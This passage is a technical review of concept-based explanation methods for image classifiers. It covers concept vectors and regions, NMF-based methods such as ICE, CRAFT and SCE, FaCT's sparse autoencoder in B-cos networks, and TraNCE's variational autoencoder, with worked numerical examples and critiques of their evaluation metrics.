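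They chose the cut for "car" by hand, so the number of groups isn't a fixed property of the network. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports the same difficulty with a neuron that responds to both coral scenes and scuba divers. Clustering gives two concept vectors at one distance threshold and only one at a higher threshold. A car's distance from the camera also varies continuously, so any boundary between near and distant cars is partly arbitrary.

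To measure confusion between concepts, Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the vectors of all concepts together. An automatic rule splits a cluster unless more than 80% of its vectors belong to one concept or it contains less than 5% of all vectors. Purity is the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. For example, a cluster with six vectors for cars, three for trucks and one for buses has a purity of 0.6.

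In the last layer tested, purity on MS COCO was 0.47 for EfficientNet and 0.30 for MobileNetV3, another convolutional classifier. On PASCAL VOC, which has simpler scenes, purity was 0.60 and 0.38, respectively. With about 20 equally common concepts, large random clusters would score a little above 0.05, so the vectors carry information about the concepts. But most clusters are far from pure, and more than 20% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to a different concept.

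The number of clusters is less informative. Mikriukov and colleagues found about 17 to 21 on MS COCO and take this many clusters as further evidence against single vectors. But if no cluster reached 80% purity, the rule would produce more than 20 clusters regardless of the data's structure.

All six networks had trouble separating cars, trucks and buses from one another, buses from trains, and cats from dogs. Some confusion came from the labels, which occasionally mark the same vehicle as both a car and a truck. "Truck" also covers vans, pickups and articulated lorries. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 hardly separated boats from elephants, probably because both appeared near water.

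These pairwise results depend on a fragile measure. It divides the smallest distance between any two vectors of different concepts by the largest distance between any two vectors in the combined set. A single vehicle with both labels can bring this ratio close to zero, even if all other cars are far from all other trucks.

### Where the average lands

A two-dimensional example shows how sub-concepts can cause a detector to make errors. Suppose two near cars have the vectors (4, 0) and (5, 1), and two distant cars have (0, 4) and (1, 5). Their mean is (2.5, 2.5), which lies between the two groups. A truck has the vector (4, 4), and a stretch of empty road has (1, 1). The last column gives the higher of the cosine similarities to the two group means, (4.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 4.5).

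| Region | Vector | Cosine to overall mean | Distance to overall mean | Higher cosine to a group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near car | (4, 0) | 0.71 | 2.92 | 0.99 |
| Near car | (5, 1) | 0.83 | 2.92 | 1.00 |
| Distant car | (0, 4) | 0.71 | 2.92 | 0.99 |
| Distant car | (1, 5) | 0.83 | 2.92 | 1.00 |
| Truck | (4, 4) | 1.00 | 2.12 | 0.78 |
| Empty road | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 2.12 | 0.78 |

The truck and the road both match the mean better than any car does, by cosine similarity and by distance. Any threshold that accepts a car therefore also accepts the truck and the road. A threshold of 0.9 accepts only these two non-examples.

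Two vectors, one for each group, solve the problem. If a region counts as a car when its cosine similarity to either group mean exceeds 0.9, all four cars pass and the other two regions fail. PACE, which learns its concept vectors without labels, might also learn one vector for each group. The user would then see two concepts and have to recognise both as cars.

Adding vectors can make false alarms more common, because each one gives unrelated regions another chance to exceed the threshold. With one vector for every training picture, the detector would mostly memorise examples. Researchers therefore have to choose how many vectors to use by testing different numbers on new pictures.

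In this example, no single vector can classify all six regions correctly, even with an added constant and more training. The point (2, 2) lies halfway between the cars at (4, 0) and (0, 4), and also on the straight line from the road to the truck. A linear classifier that accepts both cars must therefore accept (2, 2), which means it must also accept at least one of the road and the truck.

### Regions instead of directions

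*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates the same problem, using stripes as the example. A network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows has to separate the four classes, but its training doesn't require it to put the two striped animals on the same side of a boundary. If tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, a straight line can separate any two classes but not the striped animals from the plain ones. The network represents images in many more than two dimensions, so such arrangements are avoidable but still possible.

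Their method requires only that nearby points mostly agree on whether the concept is present. It measures closeness with a kernel function κ, which has nothing to do with convolution kernels and is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The concept density at a point h is its average closeness to the concept's examples minus its average closeness to the non-examples:

ρ(h) = average κ(h, examples) − average κ(h, non-examples)

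With κ = exp(−distance²/4), a new car at (4, 1) in the example above has an average closeness of 0.39 to the four cars and 0.11 to the truck and the road, so its density is about 0.28. At the truck's position, the density is −0.46. The density can be positive in two separate places, so the method doesn't require the number of groups in advance.

Computing this density requires comparing against every stored example. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore train a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel but typically keeps only some of the examples. The concept activation region is the part of the feature space that this classifier assigns to the concept.

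Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and CUB's bird photographs, with 200 examples and 200 non-examples for each concept. The regions classified new examples substantially more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in the last layers. They explain that a linear boundary is easier to find in early layers, which have many more dimensions. The disadvantage of using a single direction may therefore depend on the layer.

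A second comparison is less convincing. The TCAR score is the share of a class's pictures that fall inside the concept's region. On the bird photographs, it correlated at 0.86 with the true share of pictures showing the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. But TCAV measures relevance, and a concept can be common in a class without being relevant, like the asphalt under police vans, so a good measure of relevance should sometimes disagree with the true share. The result supports TCAR as a measure of concept presence, but it doesn't show that TCAR measures relevance better than TCAV does.

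### How much a single vector loses

Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, argue that single vectors are too simple for large networks and that regions or distributions should replace them. Two of the survey's five authors also developed the local embeddings, so this isn't an independent assessment. Their own segmentation results suggest that using a single vector may lose little in practice. The table gives the average IoU on MS COCO for the last layer tested in each of the three convolutional networks.

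| Method | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single filter | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Net2Vec, 16 filters | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Net2Vec, all filters | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Mean of all local vectors | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Best-matching cluster mean | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Separate vector for each picture | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Several cluster means beat a single Net2Vec vector by only 0.01 to 0.05. The gain was similar in EfficientNet's middle layer, where the score rose from 0.40 to 0.45. These figures may overstate the advantage, because a detector would first have to find out which cluster mean best matches a new picture.

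The way the single vector is computed matters more in these results. Net2Vec, which trains its vector to separate the concept from the background, did better than the mean of the local vectors in all three networks. The mean can fall between groups, as in the car example, while training can move the vector away from trucks and roads as far as a linear boundary allows. This is a reason to be cautious about methods that use a cluster's centre as its concept vector.

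The last row gives each local vector's score on the picture it was trained on, so it should be an upper limit. For animals in EfficientNet, however, local vectors scored 0.58, lower than the 0.64 of Net2Vec's single vector. Either the optimisation didn't reach the best local vectors or its loss doesn't track IoU closely. Either way, part of the spread between local vectors could come from the fitting rather than the network.

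Simple vectors also make explanation easier. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear alternatives make the link between a concept and the network harder to interpret. With Net2Vec, a user can see which filters contribute to "dog" and by how much, whereas a concept region provides only a set of examples and their distances.

Some concepts also vary more than others. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that convolutional networks map most pictures of a concept into a single direction. Its concepts are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, many of them narrow. The class "indigo bird" varied very little, whereas "scale", the class for weighing machines, varied greatly. Networks tended to classify the more varied classes less accurately. A class-specific method such as PACE might therefore need only one vector for an indigo bunting's blue feathers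 but several for the parts of a weighing machine.

When a single vector fails to represent a concept, the failure can indicate how the network treats that concept. According to *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024), irregular representations suggest either that the network hasn't identified the concept as important for its task or that it relies on a narrower sub-concept. In the paper's experiments, concept vectors generally had more influence on the class scores when the concept's examples had similar representations. Adding vectors helps if the network relies on a sub-concept, because each vector can stand for one. But if the network hasn't identified the concept as important, adding vectors could produce a detector for something that people recognise but the classifier doesn't use.

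## SCE and FaCT: concepts shared between classes

Gorillas and chimpanzees look similar, and a classifier may represent their dark fur the same way. PACE trains an independent autoencoder for each class, so it learns "fur" twice and can't show that the two concepts are the same. In the thesis summary on the NITC page, Kamakshi uses the two apes to motivate her second method, the Shared Concept Extractor (SCE), which learns one set of concepts for related classes. SCE also replaces the autoencoder with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

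### Factorising a table of activations

NMF approximates the table V, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, by the product of two smaller non-negative tables:

V ≈ S · P

The rows of P are the concept vectors, and S holds the concept scores of each position. Suppose a layer has only three channels and the pictures supply four positions. With the concept vectors (1, 0, 1) for "fur" and (0, 1, 1) for "leaves", the factorisation is exact:

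| Position | Row of V | Fur score | Leaves score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla's arm | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Chimpanzee's arm | (3, 0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Foliage | (0, 4, 4) | 0 | 4 |
| Edge of the gorilla | (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 2 |

The last row, for example, is 1 · (1, 0, 1) + 2 · (0, 1, 1). Channel 3 responds to both fur and leaves, so that channel alone can't identify either, but the factorisation separates the two. Both apes use the same fur vector because their positions are in the same table. NMF supplies only the numbers, so a person still has to look at the pictures to name the vectors.

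The usual algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between finding the best S with P fixed and finding the best P with S fixed. Each step has a clear best answer, but different starting points can lead to different final results. The best overall answer may also not be unique. If the table contained only the rows (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), in which fur and leaves always mix, those two rows would serve as concept vectors just as well as separate vectors for fur and leaves. NMF can reliably separate fur from leaves only if some positions show one without the other.

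Banning negative numbers makes the scores easier to read, because readers don't have to interpret a negative amount of leaves. It also makes the approximation somewhat less accurate. For a new position with the values (4, 0, 1), the best approximation without the ban is three parts fur minus one part leaves, which gives (3, −1, 2) and a squared error of 3. With the ban, the best approximation is 2.5 parts fur, with a squared error of 4.5.

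### ICE and CRAFT

Collins and colleagues (2018) had already applied NMF to a convolutional layer to find matching regions across pictures, such as the pyramids, animals and people in a set of holiday photographs. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, used NMF to explain class scores. Their method, ICE, modifies ACE by using feature-map positions instead of image segments, and runs a separate factorisation for each class.

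"Invertible" means that the product S · P can go back into the classifier in place of the original features, which shows how much the explanation has lost. ICE works best at the last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet-50, which averages its features over all positions and passes them to a single dense layer. If W holds that layer's weights for a class, b is its constant and U is the part of V that the factorisation misses, the class score is:

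score = mean(S) · P · W + mean(U) · W + b

The product P · W therefore gives the relevance of one unit of each concept, and it is the same for every picture. With the gorilla weights (1, −0.5, 1), a unit of fur adds 2 to the score and a unit of leaves adds 0.5. At earlier layers the relevance varies from picture to picture, and ICE has to average it over many positions.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the reconstructed features reproduced the predictions of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on the CUB birds. They used between 5 and 50 concepts per class and compared NMF with two alternatives. Principal component analysis (PCA) also factorises the table but allows negative entries, and clustering assigns each position to only one concept. PCA was the most faithful. NMF came close, though the gap grew with the number of concepts, and clustering was worst. Zhang and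 colleagues describe NMF's fidelity as superior in their abstract, but in this test it was superior only to that of clustering. The test was also fairly lenient, because each prediction was a choice among only five classes.

The argument for NMF over PCA is therefore that its concepts are easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues asked people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class and to describe each concept in one or two words. They report that NMF's concepts were the most interpretable. They also suggest discarding the classifier's final layers and using the approximate model instead when an explanation has to be exact. With 30 or more concepts, this lowers accuracy by 2–5%.

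*CRAFT* (2023) also applies NMF to one class at a time, but each row of its table holds the activations averaged over one image crop. It selects pictures by the classifier's prediction rather than their label, so the data includes pictures that the classifier wrongly assigned to the class. The paper's objection to ICE is that it treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This doesn't follow from ICE's arithmetic, because the rows of its table don't record where each position was in the picture. The two patches would be different concepts only if the network gave them different activations.

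CRAFT can also split a concept that people find hard to understand. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest scores for that concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. This could separate near cars from distant ones if the earlier layer represents them differently.

To measure relevance, CRAFT multiplies the concept scores by random masks and records how the class score Y varies. The total Sobol index of a concept is the share of this variance that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are fixed:

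T = average of Var(Y, other concepts fixed) / Var(Y)

This helps with the problem that MACE had with the fox's ears. Suppose Y is 1 if the ears or the muzzle are present and 0 if both are missing, and the masks keep each of them half the time. The variance of Y is 0.75 · 0.25 = 0.1875. The ears make a difference only when the muzzle is missing, which is half the time, and the variance is then 0.25. The average is therefore 0.125, and dividing it by 0.1875 gives an index of 0.67 for the ears and, by symmetry, for the muzzle. Deleting only one of the two from the intact picture would leave Y at 1, so both would look irrelevant. But variance has no sign, so the index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

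### SCE: one table for several classes

ICE and CRAFT still find "fur" separately for gorillas and chimpanzees. Their concept vectors lie in the classifier's own feature space, so one could compare the two "fur" vectors by cosine similarity, which PACE's separate spaces don't allow. A similarity of 0.99 would suggest a shared concept, but at 0.8, whether the concept counts as shared would depend on the threshold. *SCE*, which Kamakshi and Krishnan presented in January 2024, extracts concepts from several classes together, so a vector can belong to more than one class from the start.

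Learning concepts from all classes together takes a lot of memory with ordinary NMF, which needs the whole table of feature maps at once. The last feature map of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers, or about 0.4 megabytes at four bytes each. The maps for the roughly 1,300 training pictures of one ImageNet class take up half a gigabyte, but those for all 1.28 million training pictures take up more than 500 gigabytes. SCE therefore uses an incremental version of NMF, which processes the data in parts.

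Incremental NMF is possible because the best P depends on the data only through two small tables, SᵀS and SᵀV, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. A typical algorithm computes the scores for one batch of pictures, adds the batch's contribution to both tables, updates P and deletes the batch. With 100 concepts and 2,048 channels, the tables hold 214,800 numbers, which take up less than one megabyte. However, the scores of early batches come from concept vectors that later change, so the order of the classes can affect the result.

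SCE leaves the relevance estimate until after training, which saves computation. With shared concepts, a user can also compare the relevance of one concept for two classes. ICE's formula shows what such a comparison looks like. Suppose the chimpanzee weights are (0.8, 0, 1), so a unit of fur adds 1.8 to "chimpanzee" and a unit of leaves adds 1. A picture of a gorilla has an average fur score of 1.5 and an average leaves score of 1:

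| Concept | Adds to "gorilla" | Adds to "chimpanzee" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Leaves | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.7 | −0.2 |

If the constants are equal and the factorisation is exact, the classifier wrongly predicts "chimpanzee" because of the leaves. Fur is by far the most relevant concept for both classes, so two separate explanations would both rank it first and would not show that the leaves caused the error. According to Kamakshi and Krishnan, SCE identifies both genuine and spurious concepts that ImageNet classifiers use to group and distinguish related classes.

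SCE also estimates whether a concept encodes colour, texture or shape. This is relevant to a weakness of PACE's user study, in which viewers might call a concept "beak" when the classifier responds only to the colour yellow.

The disadvantage of leaving relevance until later is that NMF minimises reconstruction error, so it favours frequent and strong patterns, like the sky in the SRAE example, even if they don't affect any class score. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) instead first scores and filters a hidden layer's activations by their influence on the prediction, then applies NMF to what remains.

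### FaCT: concepts inside the classifier

SCE approximates the features of an existing classifier, so its explanation can differ from what the classifier computes. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid this difference by making the concepts part of the classifier. (FaCT is unrelated to FACE, a method by Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) that adds a faithfulness term to NMF.)

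FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers of a trained network. At each position, the autoencoder describes the features with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 16, 32 or 64 are active, depending on the layer. The later layers receive only the reconstructed features, so the class scores depend only on the concepts. The autoencoder learns from images of all ImageNet classes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues sampled more positions from the regions that contributed most to the prediction, which gives relevant features more weight in training.

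To trace a score back to the concepts, FaCT needs a special kind of network. An ordinary layer adds constants, called biases, which belong to no particular input. FaCT uses B-cos networks, which have no biases. A B-cos unit multiplies its input x by a weight vector w of length 1 and scales the result by how well the two align:

output = (w · x) · |cos(w, x)|ᴮ⁻¹

With B = 2 and w = (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) points in the same direction as w and gives 5 · 1 = 5. The input (5, 0) has the same length but gives only 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. The scaling factor (1 for the first input and 0.6 for the second) is fixed for any one input, so the unit acts like a linear one. For (5, 0), its effective weights are 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48).

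Consecutive linear layers can be combined into one, as with PACE's interpretable autoencoders, so for a given picture all the layers after the autoencoder reduce to one set of effective weights. If Uₖ(i, j) is the activation of concept k at a position and W̃ₖ(i, j) is its effective weight for the class, then:

score = Σₖ contributionₖ, where contributionₖ = Σᵢⱼ W̃ₖ(i, j) · Uₖ(i, j)

The contributions add up exactly to the class score. The same method traces a concept back to the pixels, because the layers before the autoencoder are also B-cos layers and the autoencoder's encoder has no biases. It can also trace a concept in a later layer back to concepts in earlier layers. In one picture of a school bus, an early-layer concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score, and one for curves contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

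Even when concept contributions sum exactly to the output, they don't show what the output would be without a concept, because the effective weights depend on the input. In the B-cos unit above, the input (3, 4) has the contributions 1.8 and 3.2. Replacing the second number with zero gives an output of 1.8 · 0.6 = 1.08. The output falls by 3.92 rather than 3.2 because the new input, (3, 0), is also less aligned with w.

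Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by deletion, using eight pictures from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They removed concepts from most to least important and measured how quickly the class score and accuracy fell. Both fell faster when the concepts were ranked by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or Sobol indices, especially at early layers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sobol indices because, with thousands of concepts, the researchers could run only 4 rounds of sampling instead of CRAFT's 32, and even that required more than 32,000 masks per picture.

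Part of the sharp fall at early layers came from a few concepts that were active in every picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these represent average features. When they protected these concepts from deletion, the sharp fall disappeared, but FaCT's ranking still did best. Such a concept can account for a large part of a score even though it gives the user no information specific to the picture.

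Adding the concepts to a B-cos network reduced its accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3% for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and for a vision transformer. On CUB, accuracy fell by less than 1%. The autoencoder also added little computation. DenseNet-121 took 108 to 112 seconds to process 50,000 images with it, compared with 104 seconds without it.

### Measuring consistency

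A faithful concept can still be unintelligible, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured whether each concept responds to similar things across pictures. Labels for object parts were of limited use, because many concepts, such as grass, helmets or a ship's mast, had no matching label. Their C²-score instead uses DINOv2, a separate vision network that learned from unlabelled pictures. For each picture I, they average DINOv2's features over the region that activates the concept, which gives one vector e(I). They then compare these vectors between pictures:

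consistency = Σ s(I) · s(J) · cos(e(I), e(J)), over all pairs of different pictures I and J

Here s(I) is the picture's share of the concept's total activation. The C²-score is the average consistency of a method's concepts minus that of a random concept, which highlights arbitrary regions. The subtraction is necessary because pictures of the same class resemble each other, which gives even a random concept a consistency of 0.40 within a single class, compared with 0.0005 across all of ImageNet.

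FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels of a B-cos network. In an earlier block of DenseNet-121, the concepts scored 0.39 and the channels 0.11. FaCT's concepts also scored higher than CRAFT's.

The comparison with CRAFT is hard to interpret because, after the subtraction, a perfectly consistent class-specific concept scores only about 0.6, while a perfectly consistent shared one scores almost 1. FaCT's set also includes concepts that respond to just one or two classes, such as a fox's head, but only the dataset-wide baseline of 0.0005 is subtracted from their scores. By this formula, a FaCT concept that highlighted arbitrary regions in pictures of a single class would score about 0.40, more than FaCT's reported averages. Comparing each concept with random regions from the same pictures would remove this advantage.

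The user study provides some independent support. Thirty-eight volunteers looked at the ten pictures that activated each concept most and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent the concept seemed. The sample contained 200 FaCT concepts and 60 channels of the B-cos network, half of each from an early layer and half from a late one. The volunteers found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels. Every volunteer's ratings of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the C²-score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of the 38.

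Volunteers saw some of FaCT's concepts with a map of the pixels responsible and others without one, and no volunteer saw the same concept both ways. The maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and the rating of one background pattern by three points. But the published breakdown covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the map. Concepts chosen for low ratings tend to score higher when rated again, even if nothing has changed, so part of this gain may be due to chance.

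The study compared FaCT with single channels. These are a weak baseline because Net2Vec had already shown that combinations of filters usually represent concepts better. The study did not include CRAFT or any other class-specific method, so it can't show whether people understand shared concepts better than class-specific ones.

### Basketball or volleyball

Sharing concepts between classes helps most in explaining mistakes. FaCT's DenseNet-121 classified a picture of basketball as volleyball, and its concepts explained why, which heat maps for the two classes didn't. Concepts for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both scores, while one other concept contributed only to "volleyball" and another only to "basketball". ACE had found jerseys to be the most important concept for "basketball", but a list for that class alone couldn't show that jerseys also count towards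 "volleyball".

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied CRAFT to the same picture with a standard ResNet-50. CRAFT's concepts were easy to understand, but it produced a separate floor concept for each sport, with nothing to connect the two. This single example uses two different networks, so it illustrates the advantage but does not measure how often it matters.

A shared set of concepts can be as large as all the class-specific sets combined. For the consistency test, CRAFT learned 16 concepts for each of 1,000 classes, or 16,000 in total, while FaCT's largest sets have 16,384. A user who wants to understand only gorillas can look at CRAFT's 16 concepts for that class, but with FaCT would first have to find out which of the thousands of concepts matter for gorillas. FaCT's contributions make it possible to find the relevant concepts for each picture.

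Class-specific sets can also preserve details that a shared set loses. Suppose only one more concept can be added. A vector for foliage would reduce the squared error by 1 per picture in 40 classes, and a vector for chimpanzee ears would reduce it by 10 per picture in one class. If all classes have equally many pictures, foliage reduces the total error four times as much, so a shared factorisation would add foliage. A factorisation of chimpanzee pictures alone would add the ears, which may be what distinguishes chimpanzees from gorillas. FaCT's large number of concepts makes such losses less likely, but a method with a few dozen shared concepts would lose many such details.

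Whether two classes share a concept also depends partly on the size of the concept set. A small set may represent a cat's ear and a dog's ear with the same vector, while a larger one may have a separate vector for each. FaCT's concepts range from ones found in only one or two classes to ones like fur, which many animals share. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measure this spread with entropy, which is 0 for a concept active in only one class, 0.69 for one divided equally between two and 6.9 for one spread evenly over all 1,000. A concept with high entropy occurs in many classes but doesn't necessarily affect their scores.

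Adding a class is easier with separate concept sets, because the existing sets don't change. A shared set can describe the new class with its existing concepts, but any pattern missing from its training data ends up in the reconstruction error. Retraining can fix this, but may change the explanations of every other class. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues retrained FaCT's autoencoder with different limits on the number of active concepts, the concept sets had stability scores of 0.70 and 0.76 at the two layers they tested, so some of the concepts changed.

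FaCT also can't explain an ordinary classifier that is already in use. Someone who wants to know why a hospital's VGG-16 made a particular mistake would have to replace it with a B-cos network, which might not make the same mistake. SCE can examine the original VGG-16, but the user has to check how much of the network's class score the shared concepts account for.

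## TraNCE: a variational autoencoder in place of linear factorisation

NMF describes every position of a feature map as a weighted sum of concept vectors. *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that such sums are too simple, especially for classes that look alike, because the channels of a feature map are related in non-linear ways. Its method, the Transformative Non-linear Concept Explainer, follows ICE in many respects but replaces NMF with a variational autoencoder. Like PACE, it trains one autoencoder for each class and leaves the classifier unchanged.

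### A code with noise in it

TraNCE usually starts from the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, this layer gives a block of 7 × 7 × 2,048 numbers for each image, which TraNCE reshapes into a table with 49 rows, one for each position, and 2,048 columns. After rescaling the values, the encoder reduces each row to 1,024 numbers, then 512, then one for each concept. The user chooses the number of concepts, which is 32 in most of the experiments. The decoder has the same layer sizes in reverse.

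These layers need about 5.3 million weights, whereas 32 concept vectors from NMF contain 65,536 numbers. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so the autoencoders for five classes together have more weights than the classifier.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder gives each input one fixed code. The variational kind outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and then draws the number at random:

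z = μ + σ · ε

Here ε comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and ε = −1, then z = 1.5. The decoder has to rebuild the input from this noisy code, so codes that lie close together have to represent similar inputs.

The loss adds a second term to the reconstruction error. It is the KL divergence, which MACE also uses, between the distribution of each code number and the standard normal:

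KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

For μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 this is 2.32. It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Without this term, the encoder could make every σ tiny and place the means far apart, so that the noise would no longer matter.

According to *A variational autoencoder-based nonnegative matrix factorisation model for deep dictionary learning* (2023), the original variational autoencoder doesn't guarantee non-negative codes or weights. TraNCE makes the code non-negative by setting negative values to zero. NMF keeps both the code and the concept vectors non-negative. If concept vectors can have negative entries, concepts can cancel each other out. For example, adding one unit each of "ears" (3, 1) and "grass" (−2, 1) gives (1, 2), so the grass cancels two thirds of the ears' effect on the first channel.

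In *A Variational Autoencoder for Probabilistic Non-Negative Matrix Factorisation*, Squires, Prügel-Bennett and Niranjan (2019) draw the code from a non-negative distribution and keep the weights of the network's final layer non-negative, which gives a probabilistic form of NMF. An autoencoder can therefore be variational and still factorise linearly.

### Heat maps and example pictures

For a new picture, the encoder returns a table with 49 rows and 32 columns. Each column, reshaped to 7 × 7 and enlarged, becomes the heat map of one concept. ICE highlights the area where the rescaled map exceeds 0.5. Akpudo and colleagues object that choosing a threshold introduces human bias, and instead multiply each value by a Bessel function of itself:

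display(z) = z · J(z)

Bessel functions are wave-like curves that appear in problems with circular symmetry, such as heat flow in a cylinder. The simplest, J₀, starts at 1 and oscillates around 0. Red marks strong activations, blue moderate ones and grey weak ones.

The formula gives smooth transitions but doesn't always preserve the order of the activations. With J₀, a value of 1 becomes 0.77, but 2 becomes 0.45 and 3 becomes −0.78. The result peaks at about z = 1.26, and beyond that point a stronger activation produces a lower value. Rescaling the code to the range from 0 to 1 first would avoid this, but the function would then only compress the higher values slightly.

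TraNCE also shows five training pictures for each concept as prototypes. It selects them with an algorithm called MMD-critic, which looks for a small set of examples that represents the whole collection. For a set S, the algorithm maximises:

J(S) = 2 · average closeness of S to all pictures − average closeness within S

Suppose pictures A and B are near-copies, as are C and D. Each picture has a closeness of 1 to itself, 0.9 to its near-copy and 0.1 to the other two. The set {A, B} scores 2 · 0.525 − 0.95 = 0.10, while {A, C} scores 2 · 0.525 − 0.55 = 0.50. The algorithm therefore picks one picture of each kind over two of the same kind.

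Good prototypes can still leave a concept unclear. For a concept that looked like feathers, TraNCE returned pictures of both eagles and macaws, and Akpudo and colleagues ask which bird's feathers the concept represents.

### Adding up a local explanation

TraNCE explains a single prediction with two numbers for each concept. The similarity measures how strongly the concept is present in the picture. The weight measures how much the class score rises with a small step along the concept vector, as in TCAV. Their product is the concept's contribution, and the contributions add up to a total for the class.

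At ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the weight follows from the same formula as in ICE: it is the sum of the products of the concept vector's entries with the dense layer's weights for the class. Suppose there are three channels, with the weights (2, −1, 1) for "Australian kelpie", an Australian sheepdog:

| Concept | Concept vector | Weight | Similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
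| Ears | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Muzzle | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Grass | (0, 2, 1) | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | | 5.1 |

The ears matter most, and the grass counts slightly against the kelpie. If the picture's average features equal the weighted sum of the three vectors, they are (2.3, 1.3, 1.8), and the dense layer's score before adding its constant is 4.6 − 1.3 + 1.8 = 5.1. The contributions then explain this score exactly.

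A non-linear decoder doesn't have to produce that sum. If it turned the same code into (2.6, 1.0, 1.8), the score would be 6.0, and 0.9 of it would belong to no concept. ICE has a separate term for whatever its concepts miss, so the user can see how much is missing. Akpudo and colleagues say that TraNCE's totals align closely with the classifier's predictions, but they compute their faithfulness scores from the decoder's output, which doesn't test this sum.

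They also give a second formula for the contribution, which multiplies the weight by the dense layer's weights instead of by the similarity. With a linear final layer, a concept would then contribute the same amount to every picture, whether or not the picture contained it. Only the first formula matches the explanations they display.

### Fidelity, Coherence and Faith

To measure faithfulness, TraNCE passes the decoder's reconstruction through the rest of the classifier and compares the resulting scores g with the original scores f. The first measure is based on the relative error that Zhang and colleagues used for ICE:

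error = Σ |f − g| / Σ |f|

Akpudo and colleagues define Fidelity with this formula, but they treat higher values as better in their tables, so they presumably report 1 minus the error. If the classifier scores two pictures 10 and 20 and their reconstructions 9 and 21, the error is 2/30 and Fidelity is 93.3%.

They combine it with a measure called Coherence, which they had already added to ICE a year earlier, as Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Coherentice*. Coherence comes from signal processing. It treats the two lists of scores as signals, splits them into frequencies with a Fourier transform, and measures how consistently they vary together at each frequency s:

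γ²(s) = |G_fg(s)|² / (G_ff(s) · G_gg(s))

G_ff and G_gg are the average strengths of the two signals at that frequency, and G_fg is the average of their product. The TraNCE paper prints different terms in the fraction, but its derivation leads to the formula given here. The averages have to cover several stretches of the signals, because the fraction is always 1 for a single stretch.

Suppose f has strengths 3 and 5 in two stretches, and g has strengths 1.5 and 2.5. Then G_fg is 8.5, G_ff is 17 and G_gg is 4.25, so γ² is 8.5² / (17 · 4.25) = 1. Coherence is perfect even though g is half as strong as f. If f were 3 in both stretches and g were 3 and then −3, G_fg and the Coherence would be zero.

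The combined score is the average of the two:

Faith = (Fidelity + γ²) / 2

An explainer that halves every class score has a Fidelity of 50% and a Coherence of 100%, which gives a Faith score of 75%. Akpudo and colleagues defend such results by arguing that people can accept imperfect concepts as long as they are consistent. They call an explainer coherent if its prototypes agree with the distinctive regions of a picture, but their formula for Coherence uses only class scores. A concept can therefore mean "ear" in one picture and "grass" in the next without lowering Coherence, as long as the explainer's class scores still follow the classifier's.

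Faith also makes methods look more alike than Fidelity does. Every concept-based method in the comparison had a Coherence of at least 98%, so the differences in Faith are roughly half the differences in Fidelity.

### Comparison with ICE and CRAFT

Akpudo and colleagues compared TraNCE with other methods on four ImageNet classes and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, using 32 concepts. The table gives the Faith scores in per cent. ICE appears twice, once with NMF and once with PCA.

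| Network and class | ACE | ICE, NMF | ICE, PCA | CRAFT | TraNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, kelpie | 95.0 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-50, Chihuahua | 94.5 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
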